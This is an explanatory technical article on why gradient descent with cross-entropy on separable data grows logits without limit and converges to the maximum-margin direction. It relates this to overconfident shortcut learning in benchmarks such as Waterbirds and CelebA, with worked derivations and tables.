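# How cross-entropy training maximizes margins and grows logits without limit on shortcut features

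## Logits, margins, shortcuts and minority groups

An image classifier trained in the ordinary way will often label a photograph of a clearly visible waterbird on land as "landbird", and it may assign that label a probability close to 1. In nearly all of the training photographs, waterbirds appeared over water and landbirds over land, so the classifier learned to rely on the background. This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model bases its predictions on a feature that is correlated with the label in the training data but may not be in later data. Reliance on the background explains the wrong label, but not why its probability is so high.

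In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) measured how misplaced such confidence can be by converting a classifier's probabilities into prediction sets, lists of labels meant to include the right one 90% of the time. In one experiment, the sets included the right label for 89% of all test images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. A set can include both labels when their scores are close, so a miss means the right label scored too low to be included.

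Separate research communities discovered this problem independently and gave it different names. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, find it called "spurious correlation", "simplicity bias" and the "Clever Hans effect", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. Their examples include one classifier that recognized horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture and another that recognized wolves by the snow behind them. The consequences are more serious in medicine. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a network to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays in which most of the sick patients already had a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. When drain and disease went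 together, the network ranked a sick patient above a healthy one 99.5% of the time. When the sick patients had no drain and the healthy patients had one, it did so only 23% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance.

### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each class, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials, so that class i receives

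p_i = exp(f_i) / (exp(f_1) + ... + exp(f_k)).

The predicted class is the one with the largest logit. During training, an algorithm such as gradient descent adjusts the model's weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers a loss. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which for a single example is minus the natural logarithm of the true class's softmax probability. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all training examples.

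Only differences between logits matter to softmax, since adding the same number to every logit cancels out. With two classes this leaves a single quantity, the gap between the two logits, and the probability of the higher-scoring class is 1 / (1 + exp(-gap)). It is convenient to write the two labels as +1 and -1 and let the model produce one number, the logit of class +1 minus the logit of class -1. The margin of an example is its label times this output. A positive margin means a correct prediction, a negative margin means an error, and cross-entropy takes the form

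loss = log(1 + exp(-margin)).

Suppose the logits for some image are 1.5 and 0.5, and multiply both by 2, by 5 and by 10.

| Logits | Gap | Probability of predicted class | Loss if the prediction is right | Loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 and 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 7.5 and 2.5 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 5.01 |
| 15 and 5 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 10.00 |

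The first class has the highest probability in every row, and that probability rises from about three in four to near certainty, although only the scale of the logits changes. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for any number of classes, multiplying all logits by a constant greater than 1 leaves the predicted class unchanged and never lowers its probability. This is because the probability of the predicted class depends only on how far its logit exceeds each of the others, and the multiplication increases those differences.

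Wei and colleagues split an input's logit vector into its Euclidean length, called the logit norm, and its direction, which is the vector divided by that length. The direction determines the predicted class, and for a given direction, the norm determines how confident the prediction is. When the norm is large enough, softmax saturates, meaning its probabilities lie so close to 0 or 1 that they hardly differ between inputs. This spoils a common method of out-of-distribution detection, which flags unfamiliar inputs by their low confidence. Wei and colleagues therefore proposed logit normalization, a loss that removes the logit norm's influence on training.

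The table also shows the incentive for large logits. When the model already classifies an example correctly, scaling up its logits lowers the loss without changing the prediction. When the example is misclassified, scaling them up raises the loss by roughly as much as it widens the gap between the highest wrong logit and the correct one.

### Separable data

The simplest classifier is linear. It multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds the results, so an input x and a weight vector w give the output w·x. Doubling w doubles every output but doesn't change the predicted labels. As with the logits, the direction of w determines the labels, and its length determines how confident the predictions are.

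Training data are separable if some setting of the model's parameters classifies every example correctly. For a linear model, this means that some weight vector w gives every training example a positive margin. Usually many directions of w do this, and the maximum-margin direction is the one whose smallest margin over the training set is largest for a given weight norm. Vardi (2022) points out in the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that on separable data the cross-entropy loss is positive for every w and approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, so there is no minimum at which training can stop.

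### Two features and four groups

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of feature. A stable feature has the same relationship to the label wherever the model is deployed. In the cases that matter most here, it completely determines the label, as the bird's body does. A shortcut feature, such as the background, is correlated with the label in training but may not be in deployment.

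Each combination of label and shortcut value defines a group of examples. The shortcut agrees with the label in majority groups and disagrees with it in minority groups. Average accuracy can hide a failure on a small group, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group.

Much of the evidence comes from two image datasets. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) built the first, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto scenes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over ocean or lake and 5% in forest, with the proportions reversed for landbirds. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. The second, CelebA, consists of celebrity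 portraits. The task is to classify hair as blond or not, and the shortcut is gender. *Mind the GAP*, a 2024 paper on robustness to such shifts, lists the training images in each group.

| Waterbirds | Images | CelebA | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | Non-blond woman | 71,629 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | Non-blond man | 66,874 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | Blond woman | 22,880 |
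| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | Blond man | 1,387 |

A rule that used only the background would label 4,555 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images correctly, or 95%, and get the other 240 wrong. CelebA is less symmetrical. Only 6% of the blond faces are male, as *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) notes, but non-blond women outnumber blond women three to one, so the most accurate rule that used only gender would call everyone non-blond. Gender acts as a shortcut by shifting the odds, since about one woman in four is blond in these data, against one man in fifty. The division into majority and minority groups fits CelebA loosely, because non-blond women are the largest group and blond men are the group that suffers.

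Some datasets of this kind are poor tests. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) set three requirements for a benchmark: ordinary training should do visibly worse on some groups than on others, different remedies should get different scores, and the benchmark should rank remedies much as similar benchmarks do. Waterbirds and CelebA did well on all three, while a popular set of ImageNet images with varied backgrounds failed all three. Even so, Waterbirds and CelebA agree only mildly in how they rank remedies, so a remedy's success on one is weak evidence that it will succeed on the other.

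Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on both datasets until it classified nearly every training image correctly, including those in the smallest groups. On new images, average accuracy was 97.3% for Waterbirds and 94.8% for CelebA, while worst-group accuracy was 60.0% and 41.1%. These figures vary a lot with the set-up. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports 74.9% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group with ordinary training, and 33.4% when the minority groups were removed from the training set.

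Large pretrained models still have this problem. In Roder and Schweighofer's test, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, without any training on Waterbirds, reached 86.5% accuracy overall but 70.6% on its worst group, even when instructed to ignore the background. CLIP, an older model that matches images to text, reached 60.0% overall and 31.5% on its worst group. Because its overall accuracy was also low, backgrounds are probably not the only cause of its errors.

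Classifiers also make these errors with high confidence. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested classifiers that abstain when their confidence falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold improved average accuracy on the remaining predictions, but it lowered accuracy in the worst group of CelebA, because more confident predictions in that group were more likely to be wrong. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell, but the worst group still had a disproportionate share of the confident errors.

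### A question of direction and a question of scale

In the X-ray example, the model may in a sense need the shortcut, which would make its reliance on it easy to explain. Where the lung leaves some doubt, the drain carries real information about the training patients, and the best possible predictor for those patients would use it. In Waterbirds, the shortcut isn't needed. Puli and colleagues stress that the bird's body determines the label, so a model could drive the training loss to zero with this stable feature alone, and it would then be right on any background.

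To reach the same loss, a model that relies on the background must also fit the 240 training images on which the background is misleading. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) conclude in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that large networks memorize such images, fitting them through details peculiar to each one that do not help on new examples. Memorization would explain how a network can correctly classify every waterbird on land in training and then fail on a large share of new ones. It does not explain why training produces a shortcut plus memorization when a single feature would have been enough.

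Many classifiers can separate the training data, and why training arrives at one that relies on the background is a question about direction. The other question is about scale, and the label counts partly answer it. Of the 3,554 training birds on land, 98.4% are landbirds. Suppose a classifier used only the background and was well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matched how often it was right. It would call any bird on land a landbird with probability 0.984, which corresponds to a logit gap of about 4. In the test set only 78% of the birds on land are landbirds, so the same probability is too high. Kina and Petersen argue that ordinary training fits the model's confidence to the frequency of the label at each value of the shortcut, so the confidence is wrong as soon as those frequencies change.

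The training frequencies could explain a logit gap of 4, but not one of 10. A gap of 10 corresponds to a probability of 0.99995, or about one error in 22,000, and no count in the table supports an error rate that low for birds on land. Something else must make the logits so large.

Fixing a classifier's overconfidence need not fix its reliance on a shortcut, and vice versa. Suppose a classifier relies on the background and gives a waterbird on land a logit gap of 10 in favor of "landbird". Dividing all its logits by ten lowers the probability of "landbird" from 0.99995 to 0.73, but the classifier makes exactly the same mistakes. If a different training method made it rely on the bird's body, most of the mistakes on minority groups should disappear, but the remaining ones would be just as confident if the logits were as large as before. The scale of a finished classifier's logits can be changed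 without changing the direction, but the two are harder to separate during training. An example with a large positive margin has almost no loss left and hardly moves the weights, so the current size of the logits affects which examples continue to shape the direction.

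## Why gradient descent on separable data never stops growing the logits

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that when gradient descent minimizes cross-entropy for a linear classifier on separable data, the weight norm grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. They also proved that the direction of the weights approaches the maximum-margin direction. Neither the margin nor the norm appears in the loss, so the preference for this separator comes from gradient descent. Researchers call such a preference an implicit bias.

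### The theorem

Multiplying each input by its label simplifies the notation. Write z_n = y_n x_n for training example n. Its margin is then w·z_n, and w classifies the whole training set correctly if all these products are positive. Gradient descent starts from some weight vector w(0) and repeats the step

w(t+1) = w(t) - η∇L(w(t)),

where L is the sum of the losses on the training examples, ∇L is its gradient (the direction in which L rises fastest) and η is a fixed step size.

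The theorem assumes that the data are separable and that the loss on one example is a smooth function of the margin that always decreases and approaches zero. The slope of the loss must also have an exponential tail, meaning that for a large margin u it shrinks like e^(-u). Cross-entropy, log(1 + e^(-u)), meets these conditions. The step size must be small enough, given the curvature of the loss, that the steps don't overshoot. Under these assumptions

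w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is a fixed vector and ρ(t) is a residual. For almost every dataset the residual stays bounded, and in the exceptional cases it grows no faster than log log t. The first term outgrows it either way, so w(t) ends up pointing in the direction of ŵ.

The vector ŵ solves the problem behind a classical method, the hard-margin support vector machine:

minimize ||w||² subject to w·z_n ≥ 1 for every training example n.

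This finds the shortest weight vector, ŵ, whose smallest margin is 1. It gives the same direction as fixing the weight norm and maximizing the smallest margin. Scaling ŵ to length 1 gives a smallest margin of 1/||ŵ||, the largest possible for a vector of that length.

Only the data determine ŵ. The starting point and step size affect the residual, but their influence on the direction fades. With squared error, which has a finite minimum, the starting point has a permanent effect. Vardi notes that gradient descent on a linear model then converges to the minimum closest to where it began.

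### Why the weights cannot settle

Gradient descent can come to rest only where the gradient is zero, and on separable data no finite weight vector has a zero gradient. To see this, take any vector w* that separates the data. The gradient at w is the sum of ℓ'(w·z_n) z_n over the training examples, where ℓ' is the slope of the loss, so

w*·∇L(w) = Σ ℓ'(w·z_n) (w*·z_n).

Every slope is negative because the loss always decreases, and every w*·z_n is positive because w* separates the data. The sum is therefore negative at any finite w, so the gradient cannot be zero there.

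On the other hand, a standard result guarantees that gradient descent with small enough steps drives the gradient of a smooth loss toward zero. Both facts can hold only if all the slopes ℓ'(w·z_n) shrink to zero, which requires every margin to go to infinity. The weight norm then also goes to infinity, and the training loss goes to zero. If a linear model on some set of features can separate the Waterbirds training set, continued training will eventually give even unusual examples, such as the 56 waterbirds on land, arbitrarily large margins.

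### How the exponential tail selects a direction

Suppose that the direction settles down to some w∞, so that w(t) is close to g(t) w∞ with a growing scale g(t). To keep the algebra simple, take the loss to be exactly e^(-u). The gradient step then adds to the weights a multiple of

Σ exp(-g(t) w∞·z_n) z_n.

Each example pulls the weights toward its own z_n, with a strength that falls exponentially with its margin. If two examples have margins of 1 and 1.5 under w∞, the second pulls 37% as hard as the first at scale 2, 0.7% as hard at scale 10, and less than 0.005% as hard at scale 20. As the scale grows, only the support vectors, which are the examples with the smallest margin, still have a noticeable effect on the weights.

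The weights keep growing, so the starting point and all the early steps become negligible next to the accumulated pulls of the support vectors. Each of those pulls has a positive strength. The limiting direction is therefore a combination of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. After rescaling so that the smallest margin equals 1,

ŵ = Σ α_n z_n, with α_n ≥ 0, and α_n = 0 for every example whose margin exceeds 1.

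These are the optimality conditions of the support vector machine problem, and they guarantee that no shorter vector than ŵ gives every example a margin of at least 1. To see why, let w be any other vector that gives every example such a margin. Then ŵ·w = Σ α_n (w·z_n) ≥ Σ α_n, and Σ α_n = ||ŵ||² because ŵ·z_n = 1 wherever α_n is positive. So ŵ·w ≥ ||ŵ||², which is impossible if w is shorter than ŵ.

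The same reasoning explains the logarithmic growth. If the support vectors have margins of about log t, each contributes about e^(-log t) = 1/t to the gradient, and steps of size 1/t add up to about log t. This sketch assumes that the direction of the weights converges. Soudry and colleagues prove that it does by substituting ŵ log t into the gradient descent step and showing that the remaining changes to the weights stay small enough in total.

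### A worked example in two dimensions

To illustrate the theorem, Soudry and colleagues use a dataset with two positive examples at (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), two negative examples at the mirror-image points (-0.5, -1.5) and (-1.5, -0.5), and twelve random points farther from the boundary. Multiplying by the labels moves the negative examples onto the positive ones, which leaves two constraints on a weight vector (a, b):

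0.5a + 1.5b ≥ 1 and 1.5a + 0.5b ≥ 1.

Adding the two constraints gives a + b ≥ 1. The shortest vector that satisfies this inequality is (0.5, 0.5), and it meets both original constraints with equality, so ŵ = (0.5, 0.5). Its length is 0.71, so the maximum margin is 1/0.71, or 1.41. The optimality conditions also hold, since ŵ is one quarter of (0.5, 1.5) plus one quarter of (1.5, 0.5).

The training path also has an exact formula if the steps are infinitely small, the loss is e^(-u), the weights start at zero and the twelve distant points are left out. By symmetry the two weights stay equal, and all four margins equal 2a. Each example pulls with strength e^(-2a), and the four vectors z_n add up to (4, 4), so a grows at the rate 4e^(-2a). The solution is a = ½ log(1 + 8t), or

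w(t) = ŵ log(1 + 8t).

For large t this is ŵ log t plus the constant vector ŵ log 8, just as the theorem predicts.

| Time t | Weights | Margin of each example | Total training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.10, 1.10) | 2.2 | 0.44 |
| 100 | (3.34, 3.34) | 6.7 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | (5.64, 5.64) | 11.3 | 0.00005 |
| 1,000,000 | (7.95, 7.95) | 15.9 | 0.0000005 |

The margin, which here equals the logit gap, passes 10 at about t = 2,750, far above the gap of about 4 that label frequencies could explain in Waterbirds. The four data points here don't justify such confidence. The margin keeps rising by 4.6 with every hundredfold increase in training time.

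Leaving out the distant points changes little. A point with twice the margin of the support vectors would pull with strength 1/(1 + 8t)². At t = 100, that is 1/801 of a support vector's pull. Starting away from the diagonal doesn't change the limit. If a is larger than b, the example at (0.5, 1.5) has the smaller margin and the stronger pull, and it raises b more than a.

### How slowly the direction converges

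The loss and the direction improve at very different speeds. Soudry and colleagues derive these rates for almost every dataset:

| Quantity | Change with the number of steps t |
|---|---|
| Training loss | falls as 1/t |
| Weight norm | grows as log t |
| Distance between the normalized weights and the maximum-margin direction | falls as 1/log t |
| Shortfall from the maximum margin | falls as 1/log t |

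Halving the loss takes twice as many steps, but halving the error in the weight vector's direction requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. By the time the direction is accurate, the loss may be too small to measure.

The direction converges this slowly for a single training example at (1, 0). Training changes only the first weight, which grows as log t, while the second weight keeps its initial value. If that value is 1, the ratio of the second weight to the first is about 0.14 at t = 1,000 and 0.07 at t = 1,000,000. The direction improves only because the first weight grows, which makes the irrelevant second weight relatively small.

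Convergence is also slow when the data constrain every weight. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2019) analyzes two positive examples at (1, 0) and (0, 2). The maximum-margin solution is (1, 0.5), so the first weight should be twice the second. With exponential loss and initial weights of zero, the weights at time t are log(1 + t) and ½ log(1 + 4t).

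| Time t | First weight divided by second (limit: 2) | Angle from the maximum-margin direction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.54 | 6.4° |
| 10,000 | 1.74 | 3.3° |
| 1,000,000 | 1.82 | 2.3° |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 1.90 | 1.1° |

The direction of the weights can converge more slowly on larger datasets. *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis* (2019) proves a tight rate of ln(n)/ln(t) for exponential loss, where n is the number of training examples and t is the number of steps. Ignoring constants, reducing the direction error to 0.1 could then take n¹⁰ steps.

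As the weights grow, their direction changes more slowly. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, separates changes in the weights' norm from changes in their direction. The direction turns at a speed equal to the gradient's component perpendicular to the weights, divided by the weight norm. The gradient shrinks along with the loss while the norm grows, and both effects slow the turning. A confident model is therefore harder to redirect, even though a better direction would still lower its loss.

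The weights get close to the maximum-margin direction early in training, even though the final approach is slow. In the table above, they are within 7 degrees of it by t = 100, and in Bao's simulations they also roughly align with it long before the norm stops growing noticeably. Bao's proven result for this early phase is weaker. When every input has length at most 1 and the maximum margin is 0.1, the fast early alignment reaches a cosine of about 0.32 between the weights and the maximum-margin direction, an angle of 72 degrees.

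These rates are for plain gradient descent with a fixed step size. Training on random subsets of the data or with momentum leads to the same limiting direction, according to a summary in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026). *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) notes that the optimizer Adam can lead to a different direction, depending on a small constant in its update rule.

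### More than two classes

With several classes, the model has a weight vector w_k for each class k, and the logit of that class is w_k·x. For almost every separable dataset and small enough steps, Soudry and colleagues show that

w_k(t) = ŵ_k log t + ρ_k(t),

with bounded residuals. The vectors ŵ_k have the smallest possible sum of squared lengths under the condition that, on every training example, the logit of the true class exceeds every other logit by at least 1.

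The gap between the true class's logit and each other logit therefore grows at least as fast as log t on every training example. The norm of the logit vector also grows without limit, because two logits can't move arbitrarily far apart while the norm stays bounded. Cross-entropy training on separable data will give a linear model large logits if it goes on long enough, whatever the features mean.

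### Which losses lead to the maximum margin

The growth of the weights and the direction they converge to depend on different properties of the loss. Growth needs little more than a loss that keeps decreasing toward zero. *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis* proves that the weights also grow without limit and converge in direction for a broad class of losses, including those with polynomial tails, which fall like a power of 1/u instead of exponentially. With polynomial tails, however, the direction need not be the maximum-margin one.

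Nacson and colleagues show that gradient descent reaches the maximum-margin direction if the slope of the loss shrinks faster than every power of 1/u, provided that the weights and gradients converge in direction and the loss meets some technical conditions. They also show that gradient descent generally does not reach that direction when the loss has a polynomial tail.

Suppose the loss on their two examples, (1, 0) and (0, 2), is 1/u for margins u above 1, so its slope has size 1/u². The two weights then grow as the cube roots of 3t and 1.5t, and their ratio approaches the cube root of 2, about 1.26, instead of the maximum-margin ratio of 2. The limiting direction is 12 degrees away from the maximum-margin direction and achieves about 88% of the maximum margin, so training for longer doesn't close the gap.

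Under a polynomial-tailed loss such as 1/u, growing scale no longer singles out the support vectors. With an exponential tail, doubling the scale squares the ratio between two examples' pulls on the weights, so the weaker pull soon becomes negligible by comparison. Under 1/u, an example with twice the margin pulls a quarter as hard at every scale. Examples that the model already classifies with a large margin therefore keep influencing the direction of the weights, which is one reason researchers have tried polynomial-tailed losses as a remedy for shortcuts. The weights also grow faster. In this example, the first weight is about 144 at t = 1,000,000, compared with 13.8 under exponential loss.

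A polynomial tail can lead to a much smaller margin when there are many examples. For a loss that falls as 1/u^b, the best general guarantee on the final margin shrinks with the number of examples m as m^(-1/(b+1)), or 1/√m when b = 1, according to *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data* (2020). Exponential tails guarantee the maximum margin, and Ji and Dudík (2020), in *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*, see this as a justification for their common use. Nacson and colleagues offer another justification. Among the losses they study, those with an exponential tail converge fastest to the maximum margin when the step size is fixed, though they have no intuitive explanation for this.

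### Why held-out loss can rise while accuracy improves

A model that classifies all its training data correctly can still misclassify new examples, and its loss on those errors grows as the weights grow. If the limiting direction ŵ misclassifies a held-out example with margin -c, then after t steps the example's margin is about -c log t, apart from a bounded term. Cross-entropy at a negative margin is at least the margin's absolute value, so the loss on this example grows at least as fast as c log t.

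Soudry and colleagues conclude that if the maximum-margin direction misclassifies even one held-out example, the total held-out loss grows at least in proportion to log t. Other held-out examples can't offset that example's loss, because no loss can fall below zero. If the direction gives every held-out example a positive margin, the growing logits drive the held-out loss to zero.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose a held-out point with label +1 lies at (1, -2), so its margin under ŵ is -0.5. Its cross-entropy loss rises from 1.4 at t = 1 to 3.4 at t = 100, 5.6 at t = 10,000 and 7.9 at t = 1,000,000, while the training loss falls by a factor of almost a million. The direction of the weights stays the same throughout, so the predicted labels never change.

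Accuracy depends only on the direction of the weight vector, which may still be improving, so accuracy can rise while held-out loss gets worse. Soudry and colleagues therefore argue that the rise in loss doesn't mean the model is getting worse, and they recommend using the held-out error rate instead of the loss to decide when to stop training. That is fair if only the predicted labels matter, but for anyone who uses the probabilities, the model has become worse in a way the error rate doesn't measure.

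The same pattern appears in a real network, although the theorem doesn't cover this case. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network, a standard type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. They trained it without regularization for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. The weight norm in the table is the last layer's.

| Epoch | Weight norm | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
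|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Validation loss on held-out images more than doubled, while validation error fell by over a quarter. The weight norm rose by between 0.7 and 3.1 each time the number of epochs doubled, so its growth was only roughly logarithmic. Soudry and colleagues describe the decline in training loss as approximately 1/t, but in the table it falls by a factor of more than 3,000 while the number of epochs grows 80-fold. A deep network need not follow the rates for linear models, because its other layers are also changing.

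Dividing the validation loss by the error rate gives an upper limit on the average loss per misclassified image, because correctly classified images also add to the loss. This limit rises from 4.2 at epoch 50 to 13.3 at epoch 4,000. The last 2,000 epochs come closest to a change in only the scale of the logits, because validation error barely changed (from 8.92% to 8.9%) while validation loss rose by 17%.

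## When the maximum-margin direction relies on the shortcut

On separable data, gradient descent approaches the direction of the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. A shortcut feature gets weight in that vector only if using it makes the vector shorter. In the simplest dataset with both a stable feature and a shortcut, using the shortcut doesn't make the vector shorter.

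### Four points

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, consider inputs with two features. The stable feature equals the label y. The shortcut has size B and agrees with the label in most examples, so it is By in the majority groups and -By in the minority groups. The inputs take only four values, one for each group. Multiplying by the label leaves two: (1, B) for every majority example and (1, -B) for every minority example. A weight vector (a, b) must therefore satisfy

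a + Bb ≥ 1 and a - Bb ≥ 1.

Adding the two constraints gives a ≥ 1. The shortest vector with a ≥ 1 is (1, 0), and it satisfies both constraints, so the maximum-margin separator gives the shortcut no weight, no matter how large B is or how rare the minority examples are.

One minority example is enough for this. Without any, only the first constraint remains, and the shortest solution is (1, B)/(1 + B²). With B = 10, the shortcut then supplies 99% of every margin. A single exception brings its share down to zero. Further copies of either kind of example change nothing, because they only repeat a constraint. (Training that stops after a finite time still leaves some weight on the shortcut, but that is a matter of how fast the direction converges.)

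So a strong correlation with the label isn't sufficient to put a shortcut into the maximum-margin solution. Nagarajan and colleagues found this puzzling, because real classifiers do rely on backgrounds. Earlier theories assumed either that the stable feature predicts the label imperfectly or that the shortcut is simpler to learn, for example because only the shortcut separates the classes linearly. To rule out both explanations, they studied only tasks in which a linear boundary on the stable features determines the label. In these tasks, the shortcut takes two values in training, has its own coordinate, and is independent of the stable features given the label.

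The maximum-margin classifier still failed on such a task. Nagarajan and colleagues split MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two classes, the first five digits and the last five. They converted each image into enough random features to make the classes linearly separable, then appended a shortcut feature equal to +B or -B. In the test set, the shortcut always disagreed with the label. Test accuracy fell steadily as they raised the correlation between shortcut and label in the training set from none to perfect.

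### Geometric skew

The four-point dataset has no variation within a class, so every waterbird in it is equally easy to recognize. In real data, some examples are harder than others, and a large sample is likely to include harder examples than a small one does.

Suppose the stable feature, multiplied by the label, is as low as 1 among the many majority examples but never below 4 among the few minority examples. With B = 2, the hardest example of each kind gives the constraints

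a + 2b ≥ 1 and 4a - 2b ≥ 1.

The shortest solution is (0.4, 0.3), with a squared norm of 0.25. Using the stable feature alone requires a = 1, which gives a squared norm of 1. The shortcut allows a shorter solution because it raises the margins of the hard majority examples. It lowers the margins of the minority examples, but these are easy enough to still have sufficient margin. A new minority example whose stable feature is only 1 has margin 0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2, so this separator misclassifies it, while the stable feature alone would classify it correctly.

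Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance a geometric skew. They fit maximum-margin classifiers to MNIST and CIFAR-10 without any shortcut and found that the norm required to fit the data grows with the number of training examples. Fitting only the small minority groups therefore requires a much smaller norm than fitting the whole training set. They don't prove that the norm must grow, but they suspect it does because larger samples contain rarer and harder examples.

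This observation leads to a bound on the shortcut's influence. Let V_all be the smallest norm that gives every training example a margin of at least 1 using only the stable features. Let V_min be the smallest norm that does this for the minority examples without misclassifying the others. A shortcut weight of 1/B adds 1 to every majority margin and subtracts 1 from every minority margin. Doubling the stable-feature vector that fits the minority examples gives them margins of at least 2, so they still have margins of at least 1 after the subtraction. The combined vector therefore gives every example a margin of at least 1, with squared norm at most 1/B² + 4V_min².

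Let u = Bb be the amount that the shortcut adds to a majority margin in the true maximum-margin solution, and suppose u lies between 0 and 1. The stable features must then supply at least 1 - u on every example, which takes a norm of at least (1 - u)V_all. Since the maximum-margin solution is no longer than the combination,

u ≥ 1 - √(1/B² + 4V_min²) / V_all.

If B is large and V_min is a tenth of V_all, u is at least 0.8. As the correlation in the training data rises, the minority groups shrink, V_min falls, and this lower bound approaches 1. Nagarajan and colleagues also prove that u is positive when the skew is large enough, and derive an upper bound on u of about V_all/V_min - 1. In the four-point dataset the two norms are equal, so the upper bound is zero, which agrees with the direct calculation.

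Nagarajan and colleagues also analyze many weak shortcuts, each of which agrees with the label somewhat more than half the time. Added together, these shortcuts can classify every training example correctly, as the thousands of pixels in an image's background might. If there are 400 of them and each agrees with the label more than 75% of the time, their combined weight is provably at least five times that of a stable feature of the same size.

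### An example with private coordinates

A geometric skew can also arise when all examples are equally easy but the classifier can memorize some of them. For example, we can give each of the k minority training examples in the four-point dataset its own extra coordinate, which has size s in that example and is zero in all others. This coordinate represents a detail found in only one photograph, such as an oddly shaped branch. When we multiply each example by its label, the majority examples become (1, B, 0, ..., 0), and each minority example becomes (1, -B) followed by zeros except for an s in its own coordinate.

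Let a be the weight on the stable feature, b the weight on the shortcut and c the weight on each private coordinate. By symmetry the private weights are equal. The constraints are

a + Bb ≥ 1 and a - Bb + sc ≥ 1.

Write u = Bb again. If both constraints hold with equality, a = 1 - u and c = 2u/s. Each private coordinate has to contribute 2u, partly to cancel the shortcut's contribution of -u and partly to replace the amount u by which the stable feature's contribution has dropped. The squared norm is

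(1 - u)² + u²/B² + 4ku²/s².

Setting its derivative to zero gives

u = 1 / (1 + 1/B² + 4k/s²),

and substituting this back reduces the squared norm to 1 - u.

With B = 10, s² = 300 and k = 20, the denominator is 1 + 0.01 + 0.267, so u is 0.783. The stable feature contributes 0.217 to every margin, the shortcut adds or subtracts 0.783, and each private coordinate contributes 1.567. The margin is 0.217 + 0.783 = 1 for a majority example and 0.217 - 0.783 + 1.567 = 1 for a minority training example. The squared norm is 0.22, compared with 1 for the stable feature alone. An unseen minority example has none of the memorized details, so its margin is 0.217 - 0.783 = -0.57.

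The solution is also a combination of training examples with non-negative coefficients, which confirms that no separator has a shorter weight vector. Each minority example has a coefficient of 2u/s², or 0.0052, and the majority examples' coefficients sum to 0.112. These give a stable weight of 20 × 0.0052 + 0.112 = 0.217, which matches the solution.

| Minority training examples | Shortcut's contribution u | Squared norm | Margin of an unseen minority example |
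|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | -0.95 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.22 | -0.57 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | -0.19 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| 300 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Each exception increases the weight norm needed to use the shortcut, because the separator has to memorize that exception. Unseen minority examples get a negative margin when u exceeds one half, which happens in this example with up to 74 exceptions. The size of the shortcut, B, matters less once it is large. When k is 20, raising B from 10 to infinity increases u only from 0.783 to 0.789, but with B = 1, u would be 0.44 and the errors would disappear. As the private coordinates shrink to zero, u does too, and the solution returns to that of the four-point dataset.

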